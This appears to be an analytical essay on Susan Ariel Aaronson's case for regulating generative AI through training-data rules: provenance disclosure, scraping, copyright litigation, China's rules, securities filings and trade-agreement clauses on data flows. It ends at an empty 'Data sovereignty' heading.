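# Susan Ariel Aaronson's case for governing generative AI through data rules

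## Aaronson's work and what governing data means

Susan Ariel Aaronson is a research professor of international affairs at George Washington University in Washington, D.C., and a senior fellow of the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Canada. She came to artificial intelligence from the study of trade. She argues that governments should govern generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, by governing the data developers use to build it. Governments would set rules on how developers collect data, whether they disclose where it came from, and how it crosses borders.

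Aaronson studied history at Binghamton University and international affairs at Columbia, and earned her doctorate at Johns Hopkins in 1993, according to the Balsillie School's profile, *Susan Ariel Aaronson*. She later held posts at the Brookings Institution and the World Trade Institute. In 2019 she founded the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub at George Washington University, a small research institute that trains officials and compares how countries regulate data. The Ford and Minderoo foundations have helped fund it. She also helps lead a research institute on trustworthy AI funded by the US National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

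### From trade in data to generative AI

*Data Is Different* (2018) argued for a new approach to governing data that crosses borders. *Data Minefield?*, another early paper, looked at how AI was leading governments to rethink trade in data. In *Data Is Dangerous* (2020), Aaronson compared how the United States, Canada and Germany responded to apps that collect large amounts of personal data, such as TikTok and the fitness tracker Strava. She and Thomas Struett then wrote *Data Is Divisive* (2020), a history of what members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) had said in public about e-commerce since 1998. *A Future Built on Data* (2022) examined national data strategies and concluded that it was too early to judge whether they worked. A further paper proposed a "Wicked Problems Agency", an international body that would prod firms and governments to pool data on problems such as climate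 change.

AI policy then became the main subject of her work. For *Building Trust in AI* she reviewed the government AI programmes on a website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and found that governments had evaluated fewer than one percent of them. In an op-ed, *How to Regulate AI* (June 2023), she complained that US policy makers did not see data governance as a way to regulate AI. *Data Disquiet* (March 2024) is the fullest statement of her case that governments have dealt with training data piecemeal. Another op-ed, *AI could become the 'new steel'* (July 2024), warned of overcapacity as governments poured money into domestic AI. *The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects* (September 2024) covered the trade side of this competition between governments, and *Data Governance Is Not Ready for AI* (November 2024) argued that governments run data policy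 and AI policy separately.

Aaronson's writing from 2025 and 2026 is more about conduct. *Taking the Wrong Lesson from China's AI Strategy* criticised the Trump administration for building a unified federal data set. In *Do AI Chatbot Firms Practice What They Preach?* (2025), Moreno and Aaronson compared four chatbot firms' stated principles with their practice and found large gaps. *AI and Trade* (December 2025) assessed a WTO report on AI and recommended, among other things, that the WTO use its reviews of members' trade policies to learn about global data markets. Aaronson and Moreno's *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (February 2026) found that OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek do not name anyone on their websites who is accountable for responsible AI.

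### How developers train a language model

A large language model (LLM) is the software behind a chatbot. To make one, developers combine many collections of text and filter out duplicates and poor material. They feed the rest to a transformer, a type of neural network, which predicts how each passage continues. The training program compares each prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Over trillions of words, the model becomes good at continuing almost any text. Engineers call this stage pre-training.

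Aaronson describes the data as coming from two pools. One holds what the developer created, collected or acquired, including licensed material and synthetic data, which a computer generates to supplement or replace real data. The developer owns or controls this pool, and outsiders can seldom inspect it. The other holds scraped data. Web scraping means copying content from websites automatically with a program. It dates back to 1993, when Matthew Gray wrote the first web crawler to chart the growth of the Web. Some scraped collections are open to inspection, such as The Pile, which combines 22 smaller data sets. Journalists at The Washington Post analysed one of Google's data sets and found that the largest sources were a patent database, Wikipedia and Scribd, a subscription library. A scrape may also collect personal information and copyrighted work whose owners never agreed to its use.

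Data provenance is the record of where data came from and any changes made to it before use. Aaronson likens it to a chain of custody. For a news article in a training set, the record might give the site, the date it was copied, any licence, and anything the developer cut or translated. Without such a record, a copyright holder has trouble proving that a developer used the article, and an auditor cannot easily tell whether the text was out of date.

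In 2024 Aaronson described LLMs as "less human-like than parrot-like". The comparison comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on "stochastic parrots", a phrase Aaronson and Moreno used again in 2026. It describes current models poorly, because pre-training is now only the first stage of training. The technical documents that Aaronson and Moreno summarise describe several later stages. Google's developers tune the model on instructions and on people's preferences between answers. OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek all use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In DeepSeek's version, the model produces several answers to the same question, and each is rewarded according to how far it beats the group's average. This pushes a model towards answers that succeed, whether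 or not anything like them appeared in the scraped text. By 2026 people also use such models as agents that write and test software or work through proofs over many steps.

The correction weakens her policy argument less than one might expect. Later stages of training also need data, much of it from outside the open Web. xAI's documents, for example, list public internet text, data from users and contractors, and data that the company generated itself. Everything on that list except the public text belongs in the developer's own pool, so a law that dealt only with scraping would not cover it.

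### What data governance covers

Companies use "data governance" to mean their internal standards for storing and handling data. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2025), which offered Aaronson to journalists as an expert, opened with this corporate meaning. In *Data Disquiet*, Aaronson adopts the OECD's broader definition, under which data governance consists of "diverse arrangements, including technical, policy, regulatory or institutional provisions" that affect data at any point from its creation to its deletion. This definition covers privacy statutes, public agencies that release government statistics, technical standards for labelling data sets and trade agreements.

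There is no internationally agreed definition of data governance. The World Bank, which Aaronson also cites, divides it into four tasks: planning, making rules and standards, securing compliance, and learning from the results. Compliance matters here because a country can have a complete set of rules and enforce none of them. Governments have mostly made separate laws for different types of data, such as personal information, intellectual property and public records, but an LLM's training set mixes all of these.

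### Why data differs from other goods

Data is what economists call a non-rival good, because many people can use it without making it less useful to others. A seller can supply the same data to a hundred buyers and still keep it, whereas a steel mill that sells a beam no longer has it. Two competing developers can train models on the same collection of patents, and the patent office still has every page. *A Future Built on Data* treats this as a basic difference between data and other inputs to production. Data also fits awkwardly into the categories of trade policy. Aaronson points out that the same data can be a good and a service, or an import and an export.

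She adds that data can be both a commercial asset and a public good. She uses "public good" more loosely than textbooks do, since they reserve the term for things that nobody can stop others from using, and firms routinely keep outsiders from using their data. She means that researchers who pool data across borders may make progress on problems such as climate change, which no country can solve alone. Because an owner's profit often depends on withholding data that would benefit the public if shared, governments have to protect some data from misuse while encouraging the exchange of other data.

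The markets where firms trade data are also opaque. Aaronson writes that researchers and officials know little about supply, demand or value, and that most organisations reveal very little about what they collect. Firms with more data can build more products, which bring in more data, and their advantage grows unseen. In an April 2025 statement, she said only China had policies to create transparent data markets and to value data as an asset. Chinese standards allow companies to enter data on their balance sheets.

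For generative AI, the opacity of data matters most. Software and films are also non-rival, and copyright law has long dealt with them, though imperfectly. But if outsiders do not know what is in a company's training set, they cannot check whether it is accurate, complete and representative, as Aaronson wants it to be.

### The Hub's dataset

In 2020 the Hub's staff surveyed the binding data laws of 51 countries and the European Union. Almost all had laws on personal, public and business data. Aaronson, Struett and Zable explain in *DataGovHub Paradigm for a Comprehensive Approach to Data Governance* that counting laws gave too narrow a picture. So in 2021 the team designed a broader measure with 26 yes/no indicators under six headings.

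| Heading | Indicators in the first year | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 4 | Data strategy; AI strategy |
| Regulatory | 5 | Personal data protection law; freedom of information act |
| Responsible | 4 | Public sector data ethics framework; AI ethics framework |
| Structural | 5 | Open data portal; personal data protection body |
| Participatory | 4 | Public consultation on personal data; expert advisory body on data ethics |
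| International | 4 | OECD AI Principles; binding trade agreement on cross-border data flows |

A country scores 1 for each indicator it has in full and 0 otherwise. The score for a heading is the percentage of its indicators that the country has, and the total is the unweighted average of the six heading scores. An AI strategy, as one of four strategic indicators, adds 4.2 points to a country's total, while a freedom of information act, as one of five regulatory indicators, adds 3.3. The United Kingdom came top in the first year with 89.17, which means it was missing three of the 26 indicators.

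The Hub published four annual reports. From 2022 the sample covered 68 countries and the EU, according to George Washington University's *Data Governance Mapping Project Finds Most Countries Struggle to Govern Data* (2022). The university's *New Report Finds the U.S. Has A Lot of Catching Up* (2024) lists the United Kingdom, Australia, Germany, France and New Zealand as the top five for the fourth year running, although the Netherlands was fourth in the first ranking. Richer countries did better than poorer ones. The United States trailed the other G7 members because it had no general federal data protection law and no agency devoted to personal data. Only 42 percent of the sample had adopted responsible AI initiatives. Most governments asked for public comment on some data policy, but the researchers found only four that listened and responded.

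These answers show that a law or an office exists, but not whether anyone enforces the law or whether the office does its job. Aaronson and colleagues made no claim about effectiveness. They acknowledged that an ethical framework might be mere "bluster" and asked readers not to treat the scores as a ranking of quality. The university's 2024 announcement went further, saying that citizens of the top-scoring countries can generally trust that their data is protected. It also credited those countries with a stable environment in which AI can flourish, yet the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, were 18th and 21st in the first year's chart. The answers also omit differences in what the laws cover. The first report counted data protection laws in 37 of its 52 jurisdictions, but those of China and Malaysia applied to companies and did not cover the government's own use of personal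 data.

The choice of questions is a bigger obstacle to using the dataset in a debate about generative AI. QoG's *Global Data Governance Mapping*, a listing by a Gothenburg research institute that redistributes the data, shows that the Hub later changed several indicators, for example by adding a question on whether governments respond to consultations. Neither the first list nor the later one has an indicator on web scraping or the provenance of training data.

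Aaronson discussed the measure's shortcomings in a talk scheduled for July 29, 2025, titled *Data Governance is not Meeting its Potential to Govern AI*. The Balsillie School's announcement gives her reasons for revising it. AI was changing quickly, and people increasingly recognised that governments enforced their data rules inadequately. Developers had also found uses for kinds of data that existing rules did not cover, such as creative posts on Reddit or Instagram. The Hub's staff were considering new indicators on data sharing and data sovereignty and wanted public comment on the list.

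They kept one restriction: an indicator qualifies only if at least one government has already adopted the policy. This ties the measure to real policies, such as China's rules on data as a business asset, but it also means the dataset cannot record a gap that every government shares. In March 2024 Aaronson wrote that no nation yet required LLM developers to set out the provenance of their data, so the rule she most wanted could not have been included in the dataset at that date.

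## The case for rules on how training data is collected and disclosed

Aaronson first made the argument in her June 2023 Barron's op-ed, addressed to the US Congress. *Data Dysphoria* (Aaronson, 2023), a working paper from that August, extended it to the "data supply chain" behind language models. *Data Disquiet* is the finished version of that paper.

ChatGPT had 170 million users by March 2023, four months after its release, and Aaronson concludes that chatbots are becoming a main source of information. But they also make mistakes. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after booking. The airline refused, and a Canadian tribunal ordered it to give him a partial refund. The case shows that chatbot errors can harm people, but Aaronson's account doesn't connect this error with the chatbot's training data. She traces hallucinations,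 the false statements that a model presents as fact, to flawed data sets and to wrong assumptions made by the model. Data rules can address only the flawed data sets.

Outsiders could look for flaws in training data if they could examine it, but developers have disclosed less over time. OpenAI's 2018 paper on its first GPT model named its source, BooksCorpus, a collection of more than 7,000 unpublished books in genres such as fantasy and romance. Anyone who obtained the collection could see what the developers had used. The 2023 GPT-4 report mentions only publicly available data and data licensed from third parties. OpenAI declined to describe how it built the data set, citing competition and safety.

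Meta also began disclosing less about its training data. It reported that 67 percent of the data for its first LLaMA model came from Common Crawl, a large public archive of scraped web pages, 15 percent from a filtered data set called C4, and 4.5 percent each from Wikipedia and GitHub. For Llama 2, it publicly released the model's weights but described the data only as "a new mix" from public sources.

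Governments mostly regulate data by type. Suppose someone writes a forum post that names a patient, pastes in a newspaper paragraph and gets a drug dose wrong. Privacy law may protect the name, and copyright law may protect the newspaper paragraph. Neither deals with the wrong dose, although that is the part most likely to hurt a chatbot's user. Aaronson instead proposes governance by objective, in which rules set goals for the whole data set, whatever types of data it contains. The data should be accurate, complete and representative, and the developer should be open about it and accountable for it.

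These goals need more definition than she gives them. Under the EU's AI Act, which she quotes, data for high-risk systems should be sufficiently representative and complete "in view of the intended purpose of the system". An auditor can measure the data for a tool that sorts job applications against that tool's purpose, but a general chatbot answers questions about almost anything, so it is hard to say what complete data for it would be.

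Aaronson's method is qualitative. She discusses only governments that took specific steps on web scraping, language models or generative AI, and she acknowledges that they are not a representative sample by income, expertise or geography. This selection suits her claim about gaps fairly well, because if even these governments have no rule for the whole data set, the others probably have none either. But she does not compare results across countries, so her cases cannot show which rules work.

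### Four problems with scraped data

The copyright problem has produced the most lawsuits. In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI for using its articles to build a product that competes with the newspaper. The Associated Press instead sells OpenAI access to part of its text archive. Aaronson notes that such deals compensate media companies but not journalists. Governments have taken different approaches to copyright law. In 2021 Singapore created an exception for computational data analysis, including for commercial uses, and Japan's 2018 law allows text and data mining unless it unreasonably harms the copyright holder. The British government proposed an exception but reconsidered after a parliamentary committee objected. Aaronson thinks the problem starts earlier, when developers don't record where their material came from or make sure they have the right to use it.

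Her main example on personal data is Italy, whose data protection authority, the Garante, banned ChatGPT in March 2023 on suspicion that OpenAI was violating the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The Garante's conditions for lifting the ban included an age check and a change in the legal basis that OpenAI claimed for processing Italians' data. The Garante let the service return after OpenAI announced a set of privacy controls. Neither the age check nor the new legal basis would let Italians find out whether OpenAI had trained the model on their old posts. A developer that scrapes the Web, or relies on someone else's scrape, has no direct contact with the people whose data it uses and cannot easily find them to ask for consent. Those people would also struggle to prove that a model had learned from their data.

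Open-access sites raise the question of who should be paid for training data. Reddit is a discussion site written by its users and run day to day by unpaid moderators. In June 2023 its management decided to charge outside developers for access to its data, which cut moderators off from applications they used in their work. On June 12 the moderators of thousands of forums protested. They also felt that management ignored their contributions. Aaronson asks whether AI developers should pay such sites, and whether the people who write and moderate should get a share. She found no country that had addressed either question, although the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating whether companies like Reddit may lawfully sell their users' posts for AI training.

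The last problem is the lack of clear, universal standards for accuracy and representativeness. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, reported in 2022 that 34 percent of the world's population had never used the internet, most of them in rural parts of developing countries. In Africa 40 percent of the population was online, compared with 80 to 90 percent in Europe and the Americas. Scraped data can include what others have written about people who are offline, but hardly anything they wrote themselves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has warned that developers may choose data sets because they are available rather than suitable. A full record of provenance would show that people who are offline are underrepresented, but it would not supply the missing data.

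### What US courts have decided since

In 2024 Aaronson wrote that US courts had upheld scraping as fair use as long as it caused no harm. Fair use is the doctrine that permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted work. Her footnote, however, refers to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that some courts have found not to apply to public websites. Whether a developer breaks that law by copying pages from a site is a separate question from whether it may train a model on copyrighted text. US judges ruled on the training question in 2025.

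On June 23, 2025, Judge William Alsup held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use, calling it "exceedingly transformative", according to Goodwin's *District Court Issues AI Fair Use Decision* (2025), a law firm's summary. He also rejected the authors' argument that the model would lead to an explosion of competing works, as Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* explains. But he held that Anthropic's permanent library, built from more than 7 million pirated books, was not fair use. The company settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 books. According to JD Supra's *Billions for Books* (2025), a book qualified only if it had a publishing identification number and a US copyright registration, both of which forum posts usually lack.

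Anthropic thus paid for how it had obtained its copies, which strengthens Aaronson's case for tracking provenance. Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025) advised developers to keep detailed provenance records. But developers have an incentive to keep these records but not publish them, because a public list of sources would help copyright holders decide whom to sue.

The law on training itself remains unsettled. In July 2025 Anthropic asked for an early appeal so that a higher court could resolve conflicting fair use rulings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Asks for Early Appeal of AI Training Fair Use Ruling* (2025). The settlement followed, and the news site Forkast noted in 2026 that no court had yet issued a final, binding ruling on whether training is fair use. More suits have come since, including one in August 2026 in which two large music publishers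 accused Anthropic of one of history's "most blatant ongoing thefts of intellectual property", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic in multi-billion dollar lawsuit* (2026).

### China's data rules

Aaronson credits China with doing more than other countries to link data governance to AI governance. Its August 2023 rules apply to Chinese and foreign companies that offer generative AI services to the public in China. Providers must take their data and underlying models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and obtain consent for personal data unless the law provides otherwise. They must also take "effective measures" to improve the truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. Aaronson stresses how specific these directives are. The rules also cover copyright, privacy and data quality together,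 which is closer to governance by objective than anything else she describes.

Aaronson also reports that some analysts called the requirements both too vague and too onerous, and that others thought them impractical. These complaints are understandable, because "effective measures" sets no threshold for when a provider has done enough, and nobody can check each of trillions of words for truth. A duty of truthfulness also requires someone to decide what is true, and in China that is the government, which censors the press. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom Aaronson quotes, still thinks other governments can learn from the way China writes narrow rules and keeps revising them.

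### The remedies of 2023 and 2024

In the Barron's op-ed, Aaronson asked Congress to start with a national personal data law. The law would set out the rights of the people the data describes and the duties of firms that collect, use or sell it, and would give a data protection body explicit responsibility. She also wanted the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to write rules on the data behind AI. The SEC already required firms to disclose how they deal with cyber threats and protect personal data. Under her plan, it would also recommend that a board member and senior management monitor each firm's use of AI.

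Third, she asked Congress to re-examine the legality of scraping and, at a minimum, to consider licensing AI firms that scrape. A licensed firm would have to check its data for consistency, completeness and veracity. As evidence, she cited The Washington Post's analysis of C4, a Google data set that Meta had used for LLaMA. The journalists found pirate sites, personal data and about 200 million copyright symbols in text from 15 million websites. The power to revoke a licence would give the government a strong sanction. But Google could get a licence more easily than a small developer could, and Aaronson complains in the same article that a few large firms may be capturing much of the world's data.

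Aaronson's 2024 remedies concentrate on disclosure and omit the privacy law and the scraping licence. In *Data Disquiet* she suggests that firms report every quarter on the data they acquire, collect, store and analyse, and on how they use it. Outside auditors would check these reports. Developers would tell the auditors where their data came from and how they tested it for accuracy, validity and completeness while filtering it, and the auditors would verify that this account was complete. Timnit Gebru and colleagues had already proposed a model for such records in 2021, when they recommended that every data set come with a data sheet on its purpose, contents, collection and recommended uses. NIST suggests the same in its risk management framework, but firms don't have to follow it.

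Aaronson wants auditors to vet synthetic data too, since outsiders can seldom see it. Her three qualities fit synthetic data less well. For example, a set of computer-generated mathematics problems can be accurate, but it has no population to represent. The audits are also weak more generally, because developers would hire their own auditors. Companies hire their own accountants too, but accountants at least have agreed standards to audit against.

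She also points to the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced in December 2023. It would direct the FTC, in consultation with NIST and the White House science office, to set standards for what developers of high-impact models must tell the agency and what they must publish. The standards would cover the training data, how the developer trains the model, and whether it collects users' data while the model is in use. These duties would depend on the kind of model, not on whether its developer sells shares.

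Finally, she suggests that users, developers and policy makers favour models whose makers are more open about their data, such as BLOOM and OLMo. BLOOM came from a project in which the French government brought together researchers from 60 countries and more than 250 institutions. Anyone can use it if they sign a commitment not to use it for malicious ends such as fake news. Favouring such models needs no new law, but people would have to give up performance. BLOOM dates from 2022 and is far weaker than the chatbots most people use today.

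### The securities route and Anthropic's filing

US companies that sell shares to the public must disclose whatever would matter to a reasonable investor. Aaronson argues that this includes how a firm obtains and uses data for AI, because inaccurate or unfair data puts investors' money at risk. The $1.5 billion settlement supports her argument. Forkast called copyright liability "a material disclosure event" for AI companies approaching the stock market.

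Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the SEC on October 26 before a planned share sale, shows what securities law already leads an AI company to disclose. *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) reproduces the filing's passage on copyright, in which Anthropic states that courts have not "authoritatively resolved" how certain copyright doctrines, and the terms of open-source licences, apply to the training of AI models. The blog's author reads the passage as a good-faith defence of fair use that also warns of liability. Investors can learn from such a warning that a court might rule against the company, but not which collections the company used or how it checked them for accuracy. Aaronson's quarterly reports are meant to provide that information.

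In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) says the risk section makes up about 30 percent of the filing and objects that it treats harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. Chakravorti notes that it omits, among other things, the Kenyan content moderator whose traumatic job was to label toxic content. Labelling is part of how developers make training data, so a public report on data practices ought to cover it, but a securities rule would require that only if investors stood to lose.

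Aaronson concedes that corporate governance rules do not cover government entities, privately held firms or public benefit companies, but she is wrong about public benefit companies. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' interests against a stated public purpose, and it still had to register with the SEC before selling shares to the public. It did not have to make such disclosures earlier because it was privately held. Other AI developers may also go public. SpaceX, which also works on AI, filed for a listing in late May 2026, according to Michigan Public's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026). But each company chooses when to file. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on June 1 and published its filing almost five months later, when it had already been selling models for years. A developer that never offers shares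 to the public may never have to file.

### Consent against representativeness

Two of Aaronson's aims conflict. Consent and licensing rules let people keep their data out of a training set, but a complete and representative set requires data from as many people as possible.

Website owners can already ask AI crawlers to stay away by using robots.txt, a file that lists which pages each crawler may visit. Aaronson cites a 2023 count by Originality.AI that found 306 of the top 1,000 websites blocked OpenAI's crawler, 85 blocked Google's AI crawler and 28 blocked Anthropic's. The count is three years old, and it measured instructions that crawlers can ignore, not how much data developers lost. Developers have since come under pressure from the courts as well, and in 2025 the law firm Ropes & Gray told companies to be ready to destroy infringing data sets promptly.

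The losses are uneven. Stefan Baack of Mozilla pointed out in a 2024 study, which Aaronson also cites, that Facebook and The New York Times block Common Crawl, so nobody should treat its data as representative of the Web. Publishers with lawyers and valuable archives have the most reason to refuse consent, and their articles are among the more carefully checked texts online. A strict consent rule could therefore leave developers with lawful but less accurate data.

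Aaronson warns that people who write for open websites may start to hoard their work or stop taking part, which would leave less information for everyone. Paying them might help, and OpenAI's deal with the Associated Press shows that a licence can bring in an archive with its owner's agreement. But licences are expensive, and by her account only about 20 firms have the computing power, capital and data to build these models. Copyright exceptions like Singapore's avoid the expense by removing the need for consent. Aaronson does not say whether consent or diversity should give way when they conflict, and China's rules require both.

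The conflict is only partial, because a data set can be representative without being as large as possible. Developers can give some material extra weight, as Meta did with the most factual sources for Llama 2. But weighting cannot make up for missing text, and the third of humanity that had never been online in 2022 has left little on the Web to collect. Including these people would take deliberate work, such as recording speech or paying for local archives, and none of Aaronson's domestic remedies provides for it. Disclosure rules avoid most of the conflict, since a developer can publish its sources without removing any of them. But some owners would find their work on the list and ask the developer to remove it.

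## The case for using trade agreements, and the objections to it

A government can order the developers in its territory to disclose their sources, but a large scrape copies websites from many countries, and some of that data crosses a border on its way to the computers used for training. In *Data Disquiet*, Aaronson concludes that governments have to deal with scraping internationally. She turns to trade agreements because some already contain binding rules on cross-border data flows, which oblige members to let data move between them, subject to exceptions. More than 90 WTO members were negotiating over such rules when she wrote in March 2024. She suspects that the WTO may not be the best place to discuss scraping or the quality of training data, but she considers it the only international organization with a rules-based system that addresses data.

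Aaronson concedes that data flow rules would not settle whether scraping is legal between parties in different countries. They would set out when a government may stop data from leaving the country, for example to protect privacy. A government that thought scrapers were leaving its citizens' personal data unprotected might be able to use these rules to challenge the practice. The negotiators were not discussing scraping, generative AI, or how to make data sets accurate, complete and representative.

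In *Data Governance Is Not Ready for AI*, published that November, Aaronson warns that without internationally accepted rules for data flows, developers will find it harder to build accurate, complete and representative training data sets, and users may lose trust in AI. Her concern about completeness is plausible, since a developer that cannot take data out of a country will have less material about that country. The claim about accuracy is less plausible, because a right to move data gives nobody a reason to check the data.

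Privacy regulators have addressed scraping more directly. In August 2023 Australia's information commissioner and 11 foreign counterparts issued a joint statement reminding website operators that they must protect personal information from unlawful scraping. But the statement was not a treaty that one government could enforce against another.

### How the clauses work

The Clinton administration began promoting shared rules on data flows in 1997. The OECD then drew up principles, and negotiators wrote them into trade agreements. Maciel (2026) reports in *Data and Digital Trade Law* that, by September 2025, 74 of the 477 agreements in a University of Lucerne database had provisions on data flows. Another common provision, found in 44 of them, deals with data localization, a legal requirement to store or process data inside a country.

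The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) has rules on data transfers, computing facilities and source code. Eleven countries, including Japan, Canada and Australia, signed it in 2018, and the United Kingdom joined later. Article 14.11 requires each member to allow electronic transfers of information, including personal information, "for the conduct of the business of a covered person". A covered person is, roughly, an investor or service supplier from another member, but not a bank. Article 14.13 forbids members to make such a company use or build local computing facilities as a condition of doing business. Article 14.17 forbids governments to demand access to source code, the program as its developers wrote it, as a condition of letting a foreign company sell mass-market software.

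The articles on data flows and localization each let a government depart from the rule to pursue a legitimate public policy objective, such as privacy. The government may not discriminate arbitrarily, use the objective to disguise a restriction on trade, or restrict more than the objective requires. Other exceptions, including one for national security, apply across the agreement.

How much freedom this leaves depends on how strictly a dispute panel reads the conditions. The WTO's older agreements contain similar exceptions, and Maciel writes that governments often prove a measure was necessary but then fail the test on arbitrary discrimination and disguised restrictions. Some governments have therefore negotiated looser terms. In the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, an Asia-Pacific agreement that includes China, each member judges for itself what its security requires, and members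 cannot take disputes over the e-commerce chapter to formal settlement.

### A dispute over scraped posts

Suppose Canada bans companies from sending scraped forum posts containing personal data abroad for AI training. A Japanese developer has a Canadian subsidiary that collects such posts and sends them to Tokyo. Japan brings a case under the CPTPP.

Japan would start by showing that Article 14.11 applies. The developer is an investor from another member, and sending training data to its own engineers is part of its business, so this should be fairly easy. Canada would reply with the policy exception. Privacy is a legitimate objective, so the argument would turn to how Canada treats its own developers. If they are allowed to train on the same posts in Toronto, the ban does little to protect the people who wrote them and looks like a way of reserving the data for local industry. Canada would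 have a much better case if it barred everyone from training on the posts.

The panel would then ask whether a milder measure would be enough. Japan might propose that the subsidiary remove names before export, and Canada could answer that people are often recognisable from what they write. If Canada lost and kept the ban anyway, Japan could eventually suspend trade benefits it gives Canada.

Even if Japan won the dispute completely, the developer would not have permission to scrape. A Canadian court could still find that copying the posts broke copyright or privacy law, and Aaronson notes that Canadian courts have already found such violations. Canada could also have avoided much of the dispute by restricting the scraping itself, since Article 14.11 covers moving information and leaves how it is collected largely to domestic law.

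Suppose Canada requires provenance records instead. If it required them only from foreign developers, it would probably breach its duty to treat foreign service suppliers no worse than its own. A rule for every large developer would be safer, but most of the companies it covered might still be foreign. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) raises this problem with the EU's disclosure duties. Aaronson writes that the duties are not meant to discriminate, but that others could perceive them as discriminatory because most of the high-risk models are American or Chinese.

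A rule can seem unfair without breaching a trade agreement. The United States and China are not in the CPTPP, so they would have to complain at the WTO under its General Agreement on Trade in Services. Maciel explains that under this agreement, a government has to treat foreign and domestic suppliers alike only in sectors it has agreed to open. In those sectors, even a rule worded the same for everyone can be a breach if it gives domestic firms a competitive advantage. Canada could point out that Cohere, a developer based in Toronto, would have to produce the same records.

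The source code clause would do little to help the complainants, because a list of sources isn't source code. If Canada also demanded the program that filters the data, a developer from a CPTPP country might invoke Article 14.17, but that article protects software that companies sell, and a filtering program normally stays with the developer. The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) gives stronger protection that extends to algorithms expressed in source code, though a regulator may still demand them for a specific investigation. Aaronson's outside auditors would have no such right, but most of what she wants them to see is information about data.

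### AI nationalism

Aaronson uses the term "AI nationalism" for policies that promote domestic AI in ways that hamper foreign developers. In a September 2024 CIGI paper, revised for the Journal of World Trade in 2025, she argues that governments are limiting rivals' access to data, computing power and money. China requires security reviews before companies may send certain data abroad, and foreign firms complain that they cannot tell what counts as "important data". The EU lets personal data flow freely only to places whose protection it judges adequate, and it had approved 15 by 2024. In December 2024 the US Justice Department issued a rule against transfers of Americans' bulk sensitive data to countries such as China.

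Aaronson treats only some of these as protectionism. Privacy laws can distort trade unintentionally, and she finds that data-sharing schemes distort trade only if they exclude foreigners. She criticizes the United States most harshly, saying it has gone further than any other country in denying a rival the chips, data and capital it needs. She also thinks this hurts American developers, who need Chinese data for their models to represent the world.

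Aaronson describes her cases as selective and incomplete, and they are better evidence of what governments have done than of the effects. She also reviews several economic studies to see whether AI nationalism harms innovation at home, and finds no clear answer.

Instead of tight controls on data flows, Aaronson proposes purpose limitation, a rule that nobody may sell data for a purpose not defined when it was collected. This protects people wherever their data goes, which a ban on exports to one country cannot do. But it would stop a website from selling old posts for AI training, which brings back the conflict between consent and representativeness.

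### The argument for policy space

On October 25, 2023, the United States told the WTO that it no longer supported the proposed rules on data flows and source code (Leblond, *After USTR's move, global governance of digital trade is fraught with unknowns*). It had championed such rules for more than 25 years. Trade Representative Katherine Tai said the country needed "policy space", meaning freedom to write its own laws, and that getting ahead of the domestic debate would be "massive malpractice". ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, quotes and disputes the malpractice remark in *USTR Tai's Justification to Take a Time-out on Digital Trade* (2023).

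Tai's argument about timing has some force. Congress had not passed a general privacy law or decided how to regulate AI. Signing a treaty first would have given a future trade panel a say over laws that nobody had drafted. The Stimson Center's *The Biden Digital Trade Policy That Wasn't* traces the decision to President Biden's belief that corporate concentration and the digital revolution drive inequality. Senator Elizabeth Warren welcomed the decision as a defeat for technology lobbyists, GZERO Media reported, while labour groups and some domestic manufacturers had opposed data flow rules because they feared what other countries would ask for in return.

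Aaronson called the reversal a mistake in *The U.S.-led Digital Trade World Order is Under Attack*, a commentary Fortune published in December 2023. She argued that the United States could regulate large technology companies without disrupting data flows, and that changing sides would damage its credibility as a negotiating partner. A year later, in *Data Governance Is Not Ready for AI*, she took the American position to be that the exceptions in trade agreements leave governments too little room.

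Aaronson's boldest claim for using trade agreements, also in the commentary, is that American developers can improve their models only with more and better data, which they can get only if many nations agree to data flow rules at the WTO. This has turned out to be wrong, because no such rules exist and developers have still made their models far more capable since 2023, partly through reinforcement learning and data they generated themselves.

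In *The Digital Trade Data Heist*, published with the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, Rangel, Vipra and Wallach (2026) make a broader case against the clauses. They observe that governments increasingly regulate how companies collect, transfer and store data, for reasons including privacy, national security, taxation and competition in AI. Agreements modelled on the USMCA limit governments' use of two of these tools, namely controls on transfers and requirements for local storage.

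The USMCA's wording supports critics of using trade agreements on the question of data storage. Its ban on localization, unlike the CPTPP's, has no policy exception of its own. If Mexico required foreign developers to keep their training records on Mexican servers, where its inspectors could seize them, it would have to defend the requirement under the agreement's general exceptions. Those exceptions follow the WTO model, which governments have often failed to satisfy.

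Aaronson's reply to Tai answers part of this objection. Her remedies, quarterly reports and outside audits, require developers to disclose information but don't require data to stay in the country. A government that wants only these measures gives up little by accepting data flow rules. Her reply is a weaker answer for governments that want to tax data or use it to build a local industry.

### Data sovereignty

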